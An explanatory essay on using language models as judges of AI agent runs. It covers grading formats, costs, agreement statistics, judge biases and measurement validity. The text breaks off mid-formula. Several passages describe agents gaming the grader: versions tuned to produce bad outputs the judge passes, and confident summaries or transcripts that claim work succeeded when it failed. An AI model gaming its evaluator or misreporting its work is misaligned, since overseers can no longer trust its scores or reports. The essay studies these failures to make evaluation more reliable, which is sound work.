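# Language models as judges of AI agents: why they became the usual graders, and when their verdicts can be trusted as neutral

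## How a language model grades another system's work

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text in response. Developers use language models to answer questions and write documents, and also to grade the output of other AI systems. A model that grades is called a *judge*, and the practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Judges grade chat answers, essays, computer code and, increasingly, *agents*, which are language models that use tools over many steps, for example to search, edit files or change database records. A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, and the *transcript* is the written record of the run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Some agents also produce a piece of *finished work*, such as a report, a spreadsheet or a code change.

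### The judge as a function

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, write the judge as a function of two things:

verdict = J(output, context)

The output is the work being graded, whether a paragraph or the transcript of a whole run. The context is everything else the evaluator puts into the prompt: the task, the *rubric* (the written criteria), and perhaps a reference answer or a few graded examples. The verdict can be a score, a preference for one output over another, or a written critique.

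J is more than the model. If a developer rewords the rubric, J becomes a different function even though the model underneath is the same, so "this model is a good judge" is an incomplete claim until someone adds the prompt and the scoring rule. The definition also fixes what the judge has to go on, which is the output, the context and whatever the model absorbed in training. (Some newer judges can also run tools and collect evidence of their own.)

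### A refund, from prompt to verdict

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes an imaginary shop with a database of orders and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, who might want to return a water bottle. Under the policy, the agent must identify the customer by email address, or by name and zip code. It may accept a return only if the order's status is "delivered". Before changing the database, it must list the details and get an explicit yes. The refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card the customer already has.

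Suppose that in one run, an annoyed customer wants her $54.04 back. The agent asks for her name and zip code, finds her account, looks up the order, sees that it has arrived, and files the return to her credit card. It apologises for the trouble and tells her that $54.04 is on its way. The agent follows the policy except that it never asks her to confirm.

To have a judge grade the run, a developer writes a prompt. The checklist in *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual parts as a role, instructions, the criteria and their definitions, any references, the input, and the form of the output. Here the role might be "reviewer of support conversations", and the instructions might restrict the model to the transcript and the shop's policy. The criteria could be a list of yes/no statements. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops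 the Claude models, includes three in a refund example: the agent showed empathy, it explained the resolution clearly, and it based its reply on the policy it had looked up. Our developer adds three more for the shop's rules on identity, confirmation and where the money goes. The policy and the full transcript follow the criteria. The prompt ends with the form of the answer, which could be one line per statement, with a quotation from the transcript followed by yes or no.

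The model receives all of this as one long text and generates a reply the same way it would draft an email. An ordinary program then extracts the yeses and noes from the reply and applies the rule the developer chose. If the judge grades correctly, the line on confirmation reads "no", because the transcript shows that the agent filed the return without first getting a yes from the customer. The other five lines read "yes". Under a strict rule, a single "no" fails the run, so the verdict is a fail.

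### Scores, pairs and checklists

The developer could have asked for the verdict in another form. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, set out the formats that most later work has built on, and published the prompts. In *single-answer grading* the judge sees one output and gives it a number, from 1 to 10 in their version. In a *pairwise comparison* it sees two outputs for the same task and names the better one or declares a tie. Both prompts open by telling the model to "act as an impartial judge", and both require a short explanation before the verdict. (Whether a model becomes impartial on request is another matter.)

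Scoring each output separately takes only one call to the judge per output. But Zheng and colleagues warn that such scores may miss small differences between two outputs, and that they are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes. The judge also has to decide for itself what a 7 means unless the rubric describes it.

Comparing two outputs side by side avoids that difficulty, because each is judged against the other, but it requires more calls to the judge. Twenty versions of the support agent need 20 single scores per task but 190 comparisons, or 380 if the developer runs every pair in both orders as a precaution. A sorting procedure would need far fewer comparisons, but it works only if the verdicts are transitive, meaning that a judge which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025)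 points out that a judge's preferences can instead run in a circle, in which case sorting no longer works. A comparison also doesn't show whether either output is acceptable, since one of two refund runs can win even if both skipped the confirmation.

A judge's scores and its pairwise comparisons may disagree. The survey *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024) gives the example of a judge that scores one output 5 and another 4, but does not prefer the first when it compares them directly. Ranking outputs by score and ranking them by pairwise comparison are therefore different measurements, even with the same judge and outputs. Developers can also show the judge a longer list of candidates and have it rank them all or select the best, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *From Generation to Judgment*.

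The yes/no checklist from the refund example breaks one large judgment into small ones. A person can check each answer against the transcript, which is hard to do with a score of 7 out of 10. Anthropic recommends going further and giving each dimension of the rubric to a separate judge. It also recommends letting a judge answer "Unknown" when the material doesn't contain enough information, so that it doesn't have to make something up.

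Someone then has to decide how to combine the individual checks into one score. *SpeechGym* (2026), a training environment for voice agents, scores each check 0 or 1 and multiplies the results, so a single 0 makes the score for the whole run 0. It takes this strict rule from a successor to τ-bench. A weighted sum with a pass mark is more lenient. Anthropic argues for partial credit where a task has several parts, since an agent that verifies the customer and finds the problem but fails to issue the refund has still done better than one that fails at the start. Both approaches are reasonable, but they measure different things, and the same judge grading the same transcripts can produce quite different pass rates under each.

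Any of these formats can include a *reference answer*, a known solution for the judge to compare with the output. Without one, the judge has to work out what a good output would look like. Zheng and colleagues use references for mathematics problems, which have a correct result that can be copied into the prompt. For the refund, the reference could be the correct amount and the list of permitted payment methods. An apology to an annoyed customer has no single right answer, so a judge that relied on a sample apology might mark down a different one that was just as good.

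### Code checks and human review

A developer who wants to grade the refund has two other options. One is a *code check*, a test run by ordinary software without a model. Yao and colleagues use a program that compares the shop's database at the end of the run with the state it should be in, and searches the agent's messages for required strings, such as "54.04".

Checking the database directly is hard to improve on as a way to tell whether the return exists. The check is fast, costs almost nothing and gives the same answer every time. A judge that sees only the conversation, without the tool results, has to rely on the agent's claim that it issued the refund, even if the tool call failed. Anthropic also distinguishes the transcript, where an agent may say it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists.

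However, our run would pass this code check. The return is in the database, for the right item and to the right card, and the agent's reply contains "54.04". The final state does not show that the confirmation is missing. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a run can get full marks even if the agent issued the return without the customer's consent. The string search would also accept a message telling the customer that she will *not* get her $54.04. Code checks can also be too strict. Anthropic mentions a grader that penalised the answer 96.12 because it was checking for 96.124991 followed by further digits.

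The other option is human review. A person can read the transcript, notice the missing question, and sense that the apology sounds canned. An experienced support manager will also know things that nobody thought to put in the rubric. But human reviewers are slow and expensive, and they disagree with each other. A reviewer who sees only the conversation also can't tell any better than a model judge whether the refund went through.

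These methods work best together, each applied to the part of the run it can check. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to τ-bench, lets each task draw on five kinds of check. Code can handle four of them: the state of the database, other conditions on the final state, information that the replies must contain, and required actions. The fifth consists of plain-language statements about the conversation, such as that the agent diagnosed the cause of the problem, and a person or a model has to read the conversation to assess them. Anthropic advises using code where possible, a model as judge where necessary, and people sparingly, mainly to check the judge.

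### Measuring how often a judge is right

Checking the judge means having people grade some of the same outputs and comparing their verdicts with the judge's. The usual methods treat a person's verdict, called a *human label*, as the truth. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) state this assumption openly in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, where they suppose that the human graders agree or that some rule has settled their disagreements.

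The simplest comparison is *raw agreement*, the share of outputs on which judge and human give the same verdict, but it can be very misleading. Suppose people grade 100 runs and find 90 good and 10 bad. A judge that passes every run would have 90% raw agreement with them while catching none of the 10 failures.

Measuring two rates separately reveals the problem. *Sensitivity* is the share of good outputs that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad outputs that it fails. The judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0. Each of the 10 bad runs is a *false pass*, a bad output that the judge passes. As Lee and colleagues note, such a judge reports a success rate of 100% whatever the true rate is.

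*Cohen's kappa* puts the correction into one number. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, give the standard formula:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the human each kept their own overall pass rate but gave out verdicts at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In the example, the human passes 90% of runs and the judge passes 100%, so they would agree by chance on 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 of the runs. The observed agreement is also 0.9, so the numerator is zero and kappa is zero.

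A second hypothetical judge makes mistakes in both directions. It passes 81 of the 90 good runs and fails 8 of the 10 bad ones.

| | Judge that passes everything | Second judge |
|---|---|---|
| Good runs passed | 90 of 90 | 81 of 90 |
| Bad runs failed | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False passes | 10 | 2 |
| Raw agreement | 90% | 89% |
| Sensitivity | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Kappa | 0.00 | 0.53 |

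The useless judge scores higher than the second judge on raw agreement. Kappa ranks the two correctly, but it depends on the mix of good and bad runs. If the second judge graded 50 good runs and 50 bad ones with the same error rates, its kappa would rise from 0.53 to 0.70, while its sensitivity and specificity would stay the same. Those two measures also relate more directly to what a team will see in use. On the original 100 runs, the second judge fails 17, of which 9 were fine, so anyone who reads through its failures will spend about half the time on false alarms.

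All of these figures come from a single pass over the outputs, and a judge may not give the same verdict twice. *Reliability* is the degree to which a judge gives the same verdict when it grades the same output again. *Validity* is the degree to which its score measures what people take it to measure. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) explain that random error damages reliability and systematic error damages validity. Repeating the grading and taking the majority verdict can therefore improve reliability without improving validity. For instance, a judge that always picks the first answer, an example from Norman and colleagues, would be perfectly reliable but not valid.

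## Why model grading became the usual choice

The case for letting a model do the grading comes down to four claims:

1. Much of what language models produce is open-ended, so a program has no single right answer to match it against.
2. People can assess open-ended output, but they are too slow and too expensive for the volume.
3. A strong judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other.
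4. A grader that agrees with people that often may stand in for them.

Each claim is at least partly true, but how far it holds depends on the task. The best-known evidence on agreement comes from short chat answers that models wrote in 2023.

### Output without an answer key

Long before developers used language models as judges, they scored free text automatically, mostly by counting the words it shared with a reference text. BLEU, a 2002 metric for machine translation, measures how many of the words and short phrases in an output also appear in a human translation. ROUGE, a 2004 metric for summaries, does roughly the reverse, measuring how much of a reference summary appears in the output. You et al. describe both as efficient and reproducible, but suited only to tasks whose target can be defined in advance.

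Scoring by word overlap can favour a reply that means the opposite of the reference over one that means roughly the same. In the refund example, suppose the reference reply is "Your refund of $54.04 has been issued." An agent that writes "Your refund of $54.04 has not been issued" reproduces all seven words of the reference, while one that writes "We sent the money back to your card" reproduces only "your".

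Zheng and colleagues also criticized multiple-choice tests. They compared LLaMA-13B, which had no chat training, with Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The models scored 47.0 and 52.1 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When GPT-4 graded their answers to open-ended questions out of 10, they scored 2.61 and 6.39, a gap much closer to the difference a user would notice.

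In the same results, training a smaller Vicuna model on only about 3,000 conversations raised its score on GPT-4's scale from 2.74 to 5.95, while its MMLU score barely moved, from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that a little good conversation data can quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers. The judge's score doesn't distinguish between learning that style and becoming more capable.

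An agent's task can have a checkable result even when its replies are open-ended. A customer service agent can word an apology in many ways, but a developer can check the database to see whether the agent recorded the customer's return. A developer who chooses a model judge because the reply has no answer key may miss this better test. But someone has to write the test, and if they have only one route to the result in mind, it can reject a valid run that took another. Plenty of work, such as a market analysis, also leaves no database record that would show whether it is any good.

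### What a verdict costs

Zheng and colleagues paid their human graders, mostly graduate students, $20 to judge 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Judging the short chat answers to each question therefore cost $1 and took a little under two minutes. Langfuse's *LLM-as-a-Judge*, the documentation for a commercial tool that records and evaluates what language models do, lists a typical cost of $0.01 to $0.10 per model verdict, which is 1% to 10% of what the human graders were paid per question.

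GDP.pdf, a test of how well models work with long professional documents, has 100 tasks with a total of 1,275 grading criteria. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, has each model attempt every task five times and sends each criterion to the judge in a separate call, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. That makes 6,375 verdicts per model, which would take about 180 hours at the students' pace. At Langfuse's prices, the same number of verdicts would cost between $64 and $638.

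A team can estimate how often an agent succeeds without grading every run. Having people grade 400 runs chosen at random gives a margin of error of about five percentage points. At ten minutes a transcript and $35 an hour, the grading takes about 67 hours and costs roughly $2,300, which many companies could afford for a single launch decision. People can't keep up when the grading has to be repeated after every change to a prompt, or when a team is looking for a failure that occurs once in a thousand runs.

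The precautions that make a judge more trustworthy also eat into the saving. Take the six criteria from the refund example. With a separate judge call for each, as Anthropic recommends, Langfuse's range gives $0.06 to $0.60 per run. Splunk, which also sells monitoring software, describes sending several requests for each score, typically to different models or with different prompts, and then averaging them or taking a majority. With three requests per criterion the top of the range becomes $1.80, more than the students' dollar. (A student would charge more to read a whole agent run, and short prompts to a cheap model would cost less than Langfuse's figure, so people rarely win on price. The gap is just smaller than it looks.)

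### MT-Bench and the agreement figure

Zheng and colleagues did the most to popularize the claim that model judges agree with people as often as people agree with each other. They built two sources of human verdicts to test it. *MT-Bench* has 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions, and 58 people compared the answers in pairs, producing about 3,000 votes. *Chatbot Arena* is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. It collected about 30,000 votes in its first month.

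GPT-4 compared the same pairs. It saw each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues recorded a win only if the same answer won both times. Otherwise they recorded a tie. They defined agreement as the probability that two graders, picked at random, give the same verdict on a question picked at random. On MT-Bench it came out like this:

| | GPT-4 and a person | Two people | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
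| First answer, without ties | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| First answer, with ties | 66% | 63% | 33% |
| Follow-up, without ties | 85% | 82% | 50% |
| Follow-up, with ties | 66% | 67% | 33% |

The paper's summary gives the result as "over 80% agreement", the same level as between humans. That figure is accurate, but it excludes ties, which removes 484 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person on the first answer. The removed comparisons include those where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which are some of the judge's clearest failures.

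A judge can be nearly useless on half the material and still agree with people more than 80% of the time when ties are excluded, as another judge in the same study shows. In a test with pairs of very similar answers, Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, gave the same verdict in both orders only 23.8% of the time, and in 75% of cases it favoured whichever answer came first. Yet on MT-Bench's first answers it agreed with people 85% of the time without ties, the same as GPT-4. With ties included, its agreement fell to 54%.

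Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix that a grader that always sides with the majority will look better than people do, because of how agreement is calculated. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of people agrees, so human agreement is one third. A judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people, so its agreement is two thirds. The appendix gives the agreement between individual people and the majority vote as the ceiling, which is 90% on the first answer and 91% on the follow-up, without ties. GPT-4's 85% falls between ordinary human agreement and that ceiling, and doesn't show that GPT-4 judged better than a person.

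GPT-4 agreed with people close to 100% of the time when one model was far better than the other, and about 70% of the time when the two were closely matched. Many of the comparisons were easy because the six models ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B. The 70% figure matters more to anyone choosing between two versions of a product, where most decisions are hard. Guessing would produce 50% agreement, so the judge has limited value for those decisions.

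Zheng and colleagues were more open about bias than many who have since repeated their headline figure. Even GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both answer orders for only 65% of the pairs of similar answers. To test for a preference for length, they took 23 answers containing a list and added a reworded copy of the list to each. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 8.7% of the time. GPT-4 also gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than people gave them, but the data were too limited to establish that it favoured itself.

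When judging mathematics, GPT-4 could accept a wrong answer to a problem it had solved correctly on its own. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 got $280 when it solved the problem alone. When it judged an answer of $295, it wrote out 100 + 90 + 90, gave the sum as $295, and marked the answer correct. Across ten such questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Telling it to solve the problem first cut that to 6, and giving it a reference answer cut it to 3.

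Having the judge solve the problem first did not reliably make it accurate either. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on difficult pairs of answers in which one is objectively correct. GPT-4o scored 56.57 overall with a prompt that made it write its own reference answer before comparing, where guessing would score about 50. GPT-4o is now an old model, but old judges can stay in use for a long time. Artificial Analysis used it to grade one exam until August 2026, for the easier job of comparing answers with an answer key.

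None of this slowed adoption. In June 2023, LMSYS added MT-Bench grades assigned by GPT-4 to its public leaderboard, next to ratings from 42,000 human votes (*Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*, 2023). Langfuse now tells customers that strong judges reach "80-90% agreement with human evaluators" on many quality dimensions, comparable to agreement between people. It attributes this to "research" without naming a study or mentioning ties.

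### From chat answers to agent runs

The agreement figure, even if it is accurate, applies only to chat answers. A person who votes on a blog post about Hawaii can see the whole product, and the benchmark is meant to measure that person's preference, so the voter has little room to be wrong.

The text of an agent run is only a record of the work, and often an incomplete one. You et al. list things that a judge reading a fixed text can't observe, including files, database records, the state of a screen and live web pages. A person who reads only the same text can't observe them either. If the tool call behind a refund fails, a judge and a human reviewer may both pass the run even though the customer never got the money back. Their agreement is evidence of accuracy only when the human has seen enough to know the right verdict.

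You et al. also point out that grading can depend on facts found in neither the prompt nor the model's training, such as whether a dosage matches current prescribing information. A judge that can't look these up must rely on its training, and may mark down a valid approach it doesn't recognise. MT-Bench was unlikely to expose this problem, because its graders were graduate students answering questions about helpfulness. Zheng et al. note that their study combined accuracy, relevance and creativity into one measure and largely neglected safety.

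There is less direct evidence on agents. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) reports on agents in commercial use. For one of them, it compares three ways of deciding whether the agent completed its task. The reference was human labels that other people had independently reviewed.

| | Judge alone | People alone | People and judge together |
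|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.6% | 67.9% | 82.1% |
| Completed tasks that got a pass (sensitivity) | 53.8% | 73.1% | 76.9% |
| Passes that were correct | 66.7% | 51.3% | 71.4% |

The judge scored higher than the people, who did about as well as a grader who failed every run. These percentages fit together only if about a third of the tasks were completed, so that grader would have scored about 67%. The combination may have done best because the judge missed nearly half of the completed tasks, while the people passed many runs that had failed. The results come without confidence intervals or significance tests, so the ranking could change with more data. The study is still a better model for evidence about agents than a percentage from chat, because it uses real runs, checks the labels twice, and reports the two kinds of error separately.

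### Matching people and replacing them

Even on chat answers, a grader that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other isn't necessarily a substitute for them, because the agreement rate doesn't measure whether the grader's mistakes lean in one direction.

Suppose people compare two agents on 1,000 tasks and prefer each of them 500 times. One judge disagrees with the people on 150 tasks, 75 in each direction, so its tally is 500 to 500. Another judge also disagrees on 150 tasks, but always in favour of the agent that writes longer replies, so its tally is 650 to 350. Both judges agree with people on 85% of tasks, but only the second would lead a team to announce a clear winner between two equally good agents.

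A group of people is less exposed to this because their individual preferences partly cancel. If one of the 58 MT-Bench graders likes long answers and another dislikes them, their votes pull in opposite directions. Thousands of verdicts from one judge all share any bias that judge has, so collecting more of them makes a wrong result look more certain without correcting it.

Defenders of model judges can fairly reply that people have shared biases too, and that their votes are less firm than the word "label" suggests. When a person's vote differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Some of them were presumably correcting a mistake and others may have given way to a fluent argument, but the figures don't show how many did each.

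The safest reading is that a model may replace human graders where its errors don't favour any of the options being compared. The 2023 results don't establish this, because it is a stronger condition than high agreement with people. Model grading has since spread to finished professional work, where OpenAI's GDPval tasks come with an automated grader, and to training, where verdicts serve as rewards.

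### How common judges are

Surveys suggest that model judges are the most common automated method, but that human review is still more common. LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering* survey received 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. It found that 52.4% of respondents ran tests on prepared examples before release, and 37.3% evaluated agents in live use. Among organisations that did any evaluation, 59.8% used human review and 53.3% used model judges. Since 29.5% of respondents did no evaluation, about 38% of all respondents used model judges.

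LangChain's survey probably over-represents teams interested in evaluation tools, because respondents opted in and LangChain sells LangSmith, a product for monitoring and evaluating agents. The survey was open to the public. Nearly two thirds of respondents worked in technology, and about half were at companies with fewer than 100 people.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a separate survey from about the same time, found a similar pattern. Of its respondents, 74% relied on people to check their agents' output, 52% used model judges and 42% used fixed rules, while 39% combined a judge with human checking. Every case-study team that used a judge also had people review some of the results. Some teams had the judge output a confidence level for each response, sent the low-confidence ones to experts, and spot-checked a random share of the rest.

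More recent interviews support this, though they can't be used to update the percentages. The practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026) wanted automated evaluation but still relied heavily on their own intuition, user feedback and experts. Eleven described trying to make informal checks reusable. One found a judge more useful when it gave examples of the work's strengths and weaknesses than when it gave a number.

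Public benchmarks use judges more heavily. Artificial Analysis publishes its grading method for each of the nine tests in its main index, and for 14 more that it reports separately. Sorting them by who or what decides the score gives this count:

| | Model | Code | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests in the index | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Share of the index score | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| Tests outside the index | 7 | 5 | 2 |

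(One physics test appears in both lists, once in full and once as a harder selection. The firm also describes a further test, on scientific images, which a model grades.)

Some of the model grading is fairly mechanical. In two of the index's four model-graded tests, worth 25% of the score, the judge only checks whether an answer matches a known one. In the other two, worth 20%, it assesses open-ended work against criteria or compares two submissions. Mixed tests divide the grading between software and a judge in different ways. In the index's mixed test, on changes to real software projects, ordinary tests check the code and a judge applies a rubric, and failing any essential check gives zero. Outside the index, a test on diagnosing computer outages uses a judge only to match component names to an official list, and software then calculates the score.

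Tests graded by a model alone fell from 65% of the index in September 2026 to 45% after a revision in October. This was partly because the revision dropped GDPval-AA, in which judges compare pairs of finished work, and added a science test graded by code. So even a firm that relies on judges every day replaces them with code when it finds a suitable task.

### Judges as a built-in feature

Many teams no longer have to build a model judge themselves. Datadog's *Custom LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluators*, part of the documentation for a widely used monitoring service, explains how to set one up from a web page. The user picks a model and either writes a prompt or starts from a template, such as one that detects failures to answer. The judge can read one step of a run, the whole run, or a user's entire session. The user decides which results count as a pass and what share of traffic to grade, such as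 10%, to limit the cost. The judge then runs automatically, and a fall in its scores can trigger an alert, just as a slow server would.

Langfuse works in much the same way, and its documentation shows how easily a judge can grade the wrong thing. A run may contain several threads, such as a safety check on the user's request, the main agent's work, and a helper that drafts part of the answer. A judge set to read the whole run looks at the first thread by default, which in Langfuse's example of a trip planner is the safety check. Unless the user changes the setting, the dashboard will show scores for a step that the traveller never sees. Datadog can cause a similar problem with long runs, because it truncates any field above 250 KB before passing it to the judge.

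The judge can also change even if nobody edits its rubric. In Langfuse, judges use the project's default model unless the user assigns another, so changing the default changes the model for every judge that uses it. An agent's scores might then jump even though the agent hasn't changed.

Langfuse tells its customers to compare the judge with human verdicts before they rely on it. Datadog advises its customers to check the judge's accuracy periodically on a sample of runs, and to revisit the prompt and its examples whenever the underlying model changes. Busy teams can skip these steps. When a user saves a new judge, Langfuse sends the model a short request and refuses to save the judge if the model can't return its verdict in the required format. This is the only test Langfuse enforces, and it doesn't check whether the verdict is right.

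## What it would mean for a judge to be neutral

Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, criticise leaderboards for treating judges as "neutral, interchangeable instruments". The word "neutral" covers at least five claims, and a judge can satisfy some of them while failing others:

1. The judge measures what the decision is about. When that quality changes, the verdict changes too.
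2. It ignores features that should not matter. When only such a feature changes, the verdict stays the same.
3. It has no favourites among model makers. Two equally good outputs have the same chance of a good verdict, whichever company's model wrote them.
4. Its error rates are the same for every system in the comparison. It has one sensitivity and one specificity, and they apply to all of them.
5. It stays the same. Its error rates don't change over time, or when developers tune a system to score well with it.

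### Measuring what the decision is about

A shop choosing between two support agents wants to know which gives better service, but no database record shows that. Psychologists have the same difficulty with attributes such as anxiety, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955) called *constructs* in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. They argued that when no available measure fully captures a construct, a test of it needs several kinds of evidence, such as whether its results agree with other measures of the same thing and whether it separates groups that ought to differ.

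Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. A judge's scores may be valid for predicting which chat answers people will like but invalid for deciding whether a refund agent is ready for customers.

Messick describes two ways for a measure to fail. It can be too narrow and leave out part of what it is meant to measure, or too broad and respond to other things. A judge that reads only the conversation is too narrow for grading refunds, because it can't check whether the agent issued the refund. If it also gives higher marks for long apologies, it is too broad.

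Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven judges for both kinds of failure by editing scientific claims. Some edits changed only the wording or layout. Others made the claim go further than its evidence, for example by turning a method that may work in one river basin into one that works in all basins. Human annotators decided which edits ought to change the verdict. The judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. Most research on judge bias tests only harmless edits, and these judges do very well on that test, but so would a judge that approved every claim.

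### Ignoring what should not matter

Which features a judge should ignore depends on the criterion. In an example from Chen and colleagues, making a text more formal should not change the verdict if the criterion is whether a claim fits its evidence, but it can if the criterion is tone. Changing two words can alter a claim completely, and rewriting a whole paragraph can preserve it, so the size of an edit doesn't show whether the verdict should change.

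People can reasonably disagree about which features a judge should ignore. Messick gives the example of skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is irrelevant in a test of mathematical knowledge but was part of a broader ability that American teaching standards of the time called mathematical power. Similarly, the length of an agent's reply has no bearing on whether it refunded the right amount, but it may matter a great deal to a customer reading on a phone. Saying that a judge has no length bias therefore means little until someone has decided how much length should count for the task, preferably before anyone knows which system writes more.

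### The same treatment for every maker, system and date

Psychologists have a general name for treating groups alike, *measurement invariance*. *Scale length does matter*, a paper on how to test for it, writes the condition as

P(X | η, g) = P(X | η)

Here X is the score, η (eta) is the underlying quality, and g is the group. The equation means that once the quality is fixed, the group makes no difference to the chance of any particular score.

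For a pass/fail judge, where each output is either good or bad, the condition depends only on the judge's sensitivity and specificity. If g is the system that produced the output, invariance means that both are the same for every system. If g is the model maker, it means that the judge does not favour any maker's models. The group can also be a date. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015) note in *Measurement Invariance* that studies often compare points in time as well as groups of people.

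Invariance doesn't require equal scores. If one company's models are better, a judge with no favourites will pass more of their outputs. Katoch and colleagues separate the two effects in a formula for pairwise comparisons. Leaving aside the order of the answers, the log-odds that A beats B are

(θ_A − θ_B) + (λ_A − λ_B)

where θ is a model's ability and λ is the judge's affinity for that model. A judge has no favourites if λ is the same for all makers. (They put GPT-4's affinity for its own family at 0.411 on MT-Bench, enough to turn an even contest into roughly 60–40, but give no confidence interval.)

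A judge can favour one company without distorting a comparison between two agents that both run on that company's models. It can also have unequal error rates for two agents from the same company, perhaps because one writes confident summaries that hide its failures. A team therefore needs to check the judge's error rates on the particular agents it is comparing, even if the judge has shown no general bias between companies.

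Judges can also change when their developers update them. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. In all five comparisons between an older model and a newer one from the same developer, the average score shifted by more than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5. A school that switched from 4.5 to 4.6 between terms would have seen scores fall sharply even if the students wrote just as well as before and the judge treated them all alike within each term.

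Tuning an agent against a judge can change the judge's error rates even when the judge's model and rubric stay fixed, because the agent's outputs change. Suppose developers try many versions of an agent and keep the ones that score highest. Some of those versions are better, while others score higher only because they produce the kind of bad output that the judge passes. The specificity that the developers measured before tuning may then overstate how often the judge rejects the final agent's bad outputs.

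### Neutral, accurate, reliable

Neutrality between systems doesn't require accuracy, which is how often a judge's verdicts are right. A judge that decides by coin flip treats every system alike, but it is useless. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) defines bias as the difference between a judge's verdict and the one the same judge would have given without the unwanted influence, and adds that this ideal verdict is "not necessarily correct".

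A judge can be reliable and have neither property. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) found a judge that repeated its own verdict on 98.2% of customer-service runs but agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) warns that one common reliability coefficient can rise when a judge's errors cluster, so a judge with a higher coefficient is not necessarily more accurate. The paper recommends reporting how often the judge wrongly passes and wrongly fails each checklist item.

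A valid score requires more than neutrality between systems. Favouritism makes a score less valid because it then reflects something other than quality. But a judge can treat every system identically and still measure the wrong thing.

### Even application of a rubric that takes sides

A rubric can also give one system an unearned advantage even when the judge applies it identically to every system. Rodrigues (2026) documents such a case from his own research in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*.

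In the experiment, three agents plan a trip together, and the booking agent's instructions name the wrong destination. Rodrigues compared teams whose members exchanged no messages with teams in which every agent saw the others' output. The judge had six correct facts and an instruction to count any statement incompatible with them. Under that rule, the error rate rose from 0.289 to 0.554 when the agents could see each other's output, and Rodrigues took this to mean that the wrong facts were spreading through the team.

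But a planner might write that the booking record says Lisbon while the task says Barcelona. The planner has mentioned the wrong city to flag it, and the judge counts an error, as instructed. Agents that never see each other's work can't report such mistakes, so the rule penalised teams for communicating.

Rodrigues then had three judges re-score the saved outputs, separating wrong facts that an agent asserted from wrong facts that it attributed to someone else. Communication raised the rate of attributed errors by 0.220. It changed the rate of asserted errors by −0.021, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Rodrigues withdrew the original claim. (The new labels also come from models, human checks are still pending, and some later trials showed a small increase in asserted errors.)

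Comparing the original judge with people who followed the same instruction wouldn't have exposed the problem, because those people would have counted the quotations too, and the judge would have shown excellent sensitivity and specificity. Messick's idea of fairness covers both whether the scoring is free from bias and whether the rules behind the decision are appropriate.

Every rubric favours some behaviours over others. A rubric that requires confirmation before a refund favours cautious agents, and it should, because the shop's policy requires confirmation. One that gives credit for explaining every step favours talkative agents, which is fair only if customers want the explanation. A rubric is unfair when it rewards a system for something irrelevant to the decision, so only someone who knows the decision's purpose can tell whether the rubric is fair.

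### From error rates to pass rates

Once a team has settled what counts as success, it can work out how a judge's errors affect a comparison. Suppose an agent truly succeeds on a share θ of its runs. Its good runs pass at a rate equal to the judge's sensitivity, and its bad runs pass at a rate of 1 minus the specificity. Adding the two gives

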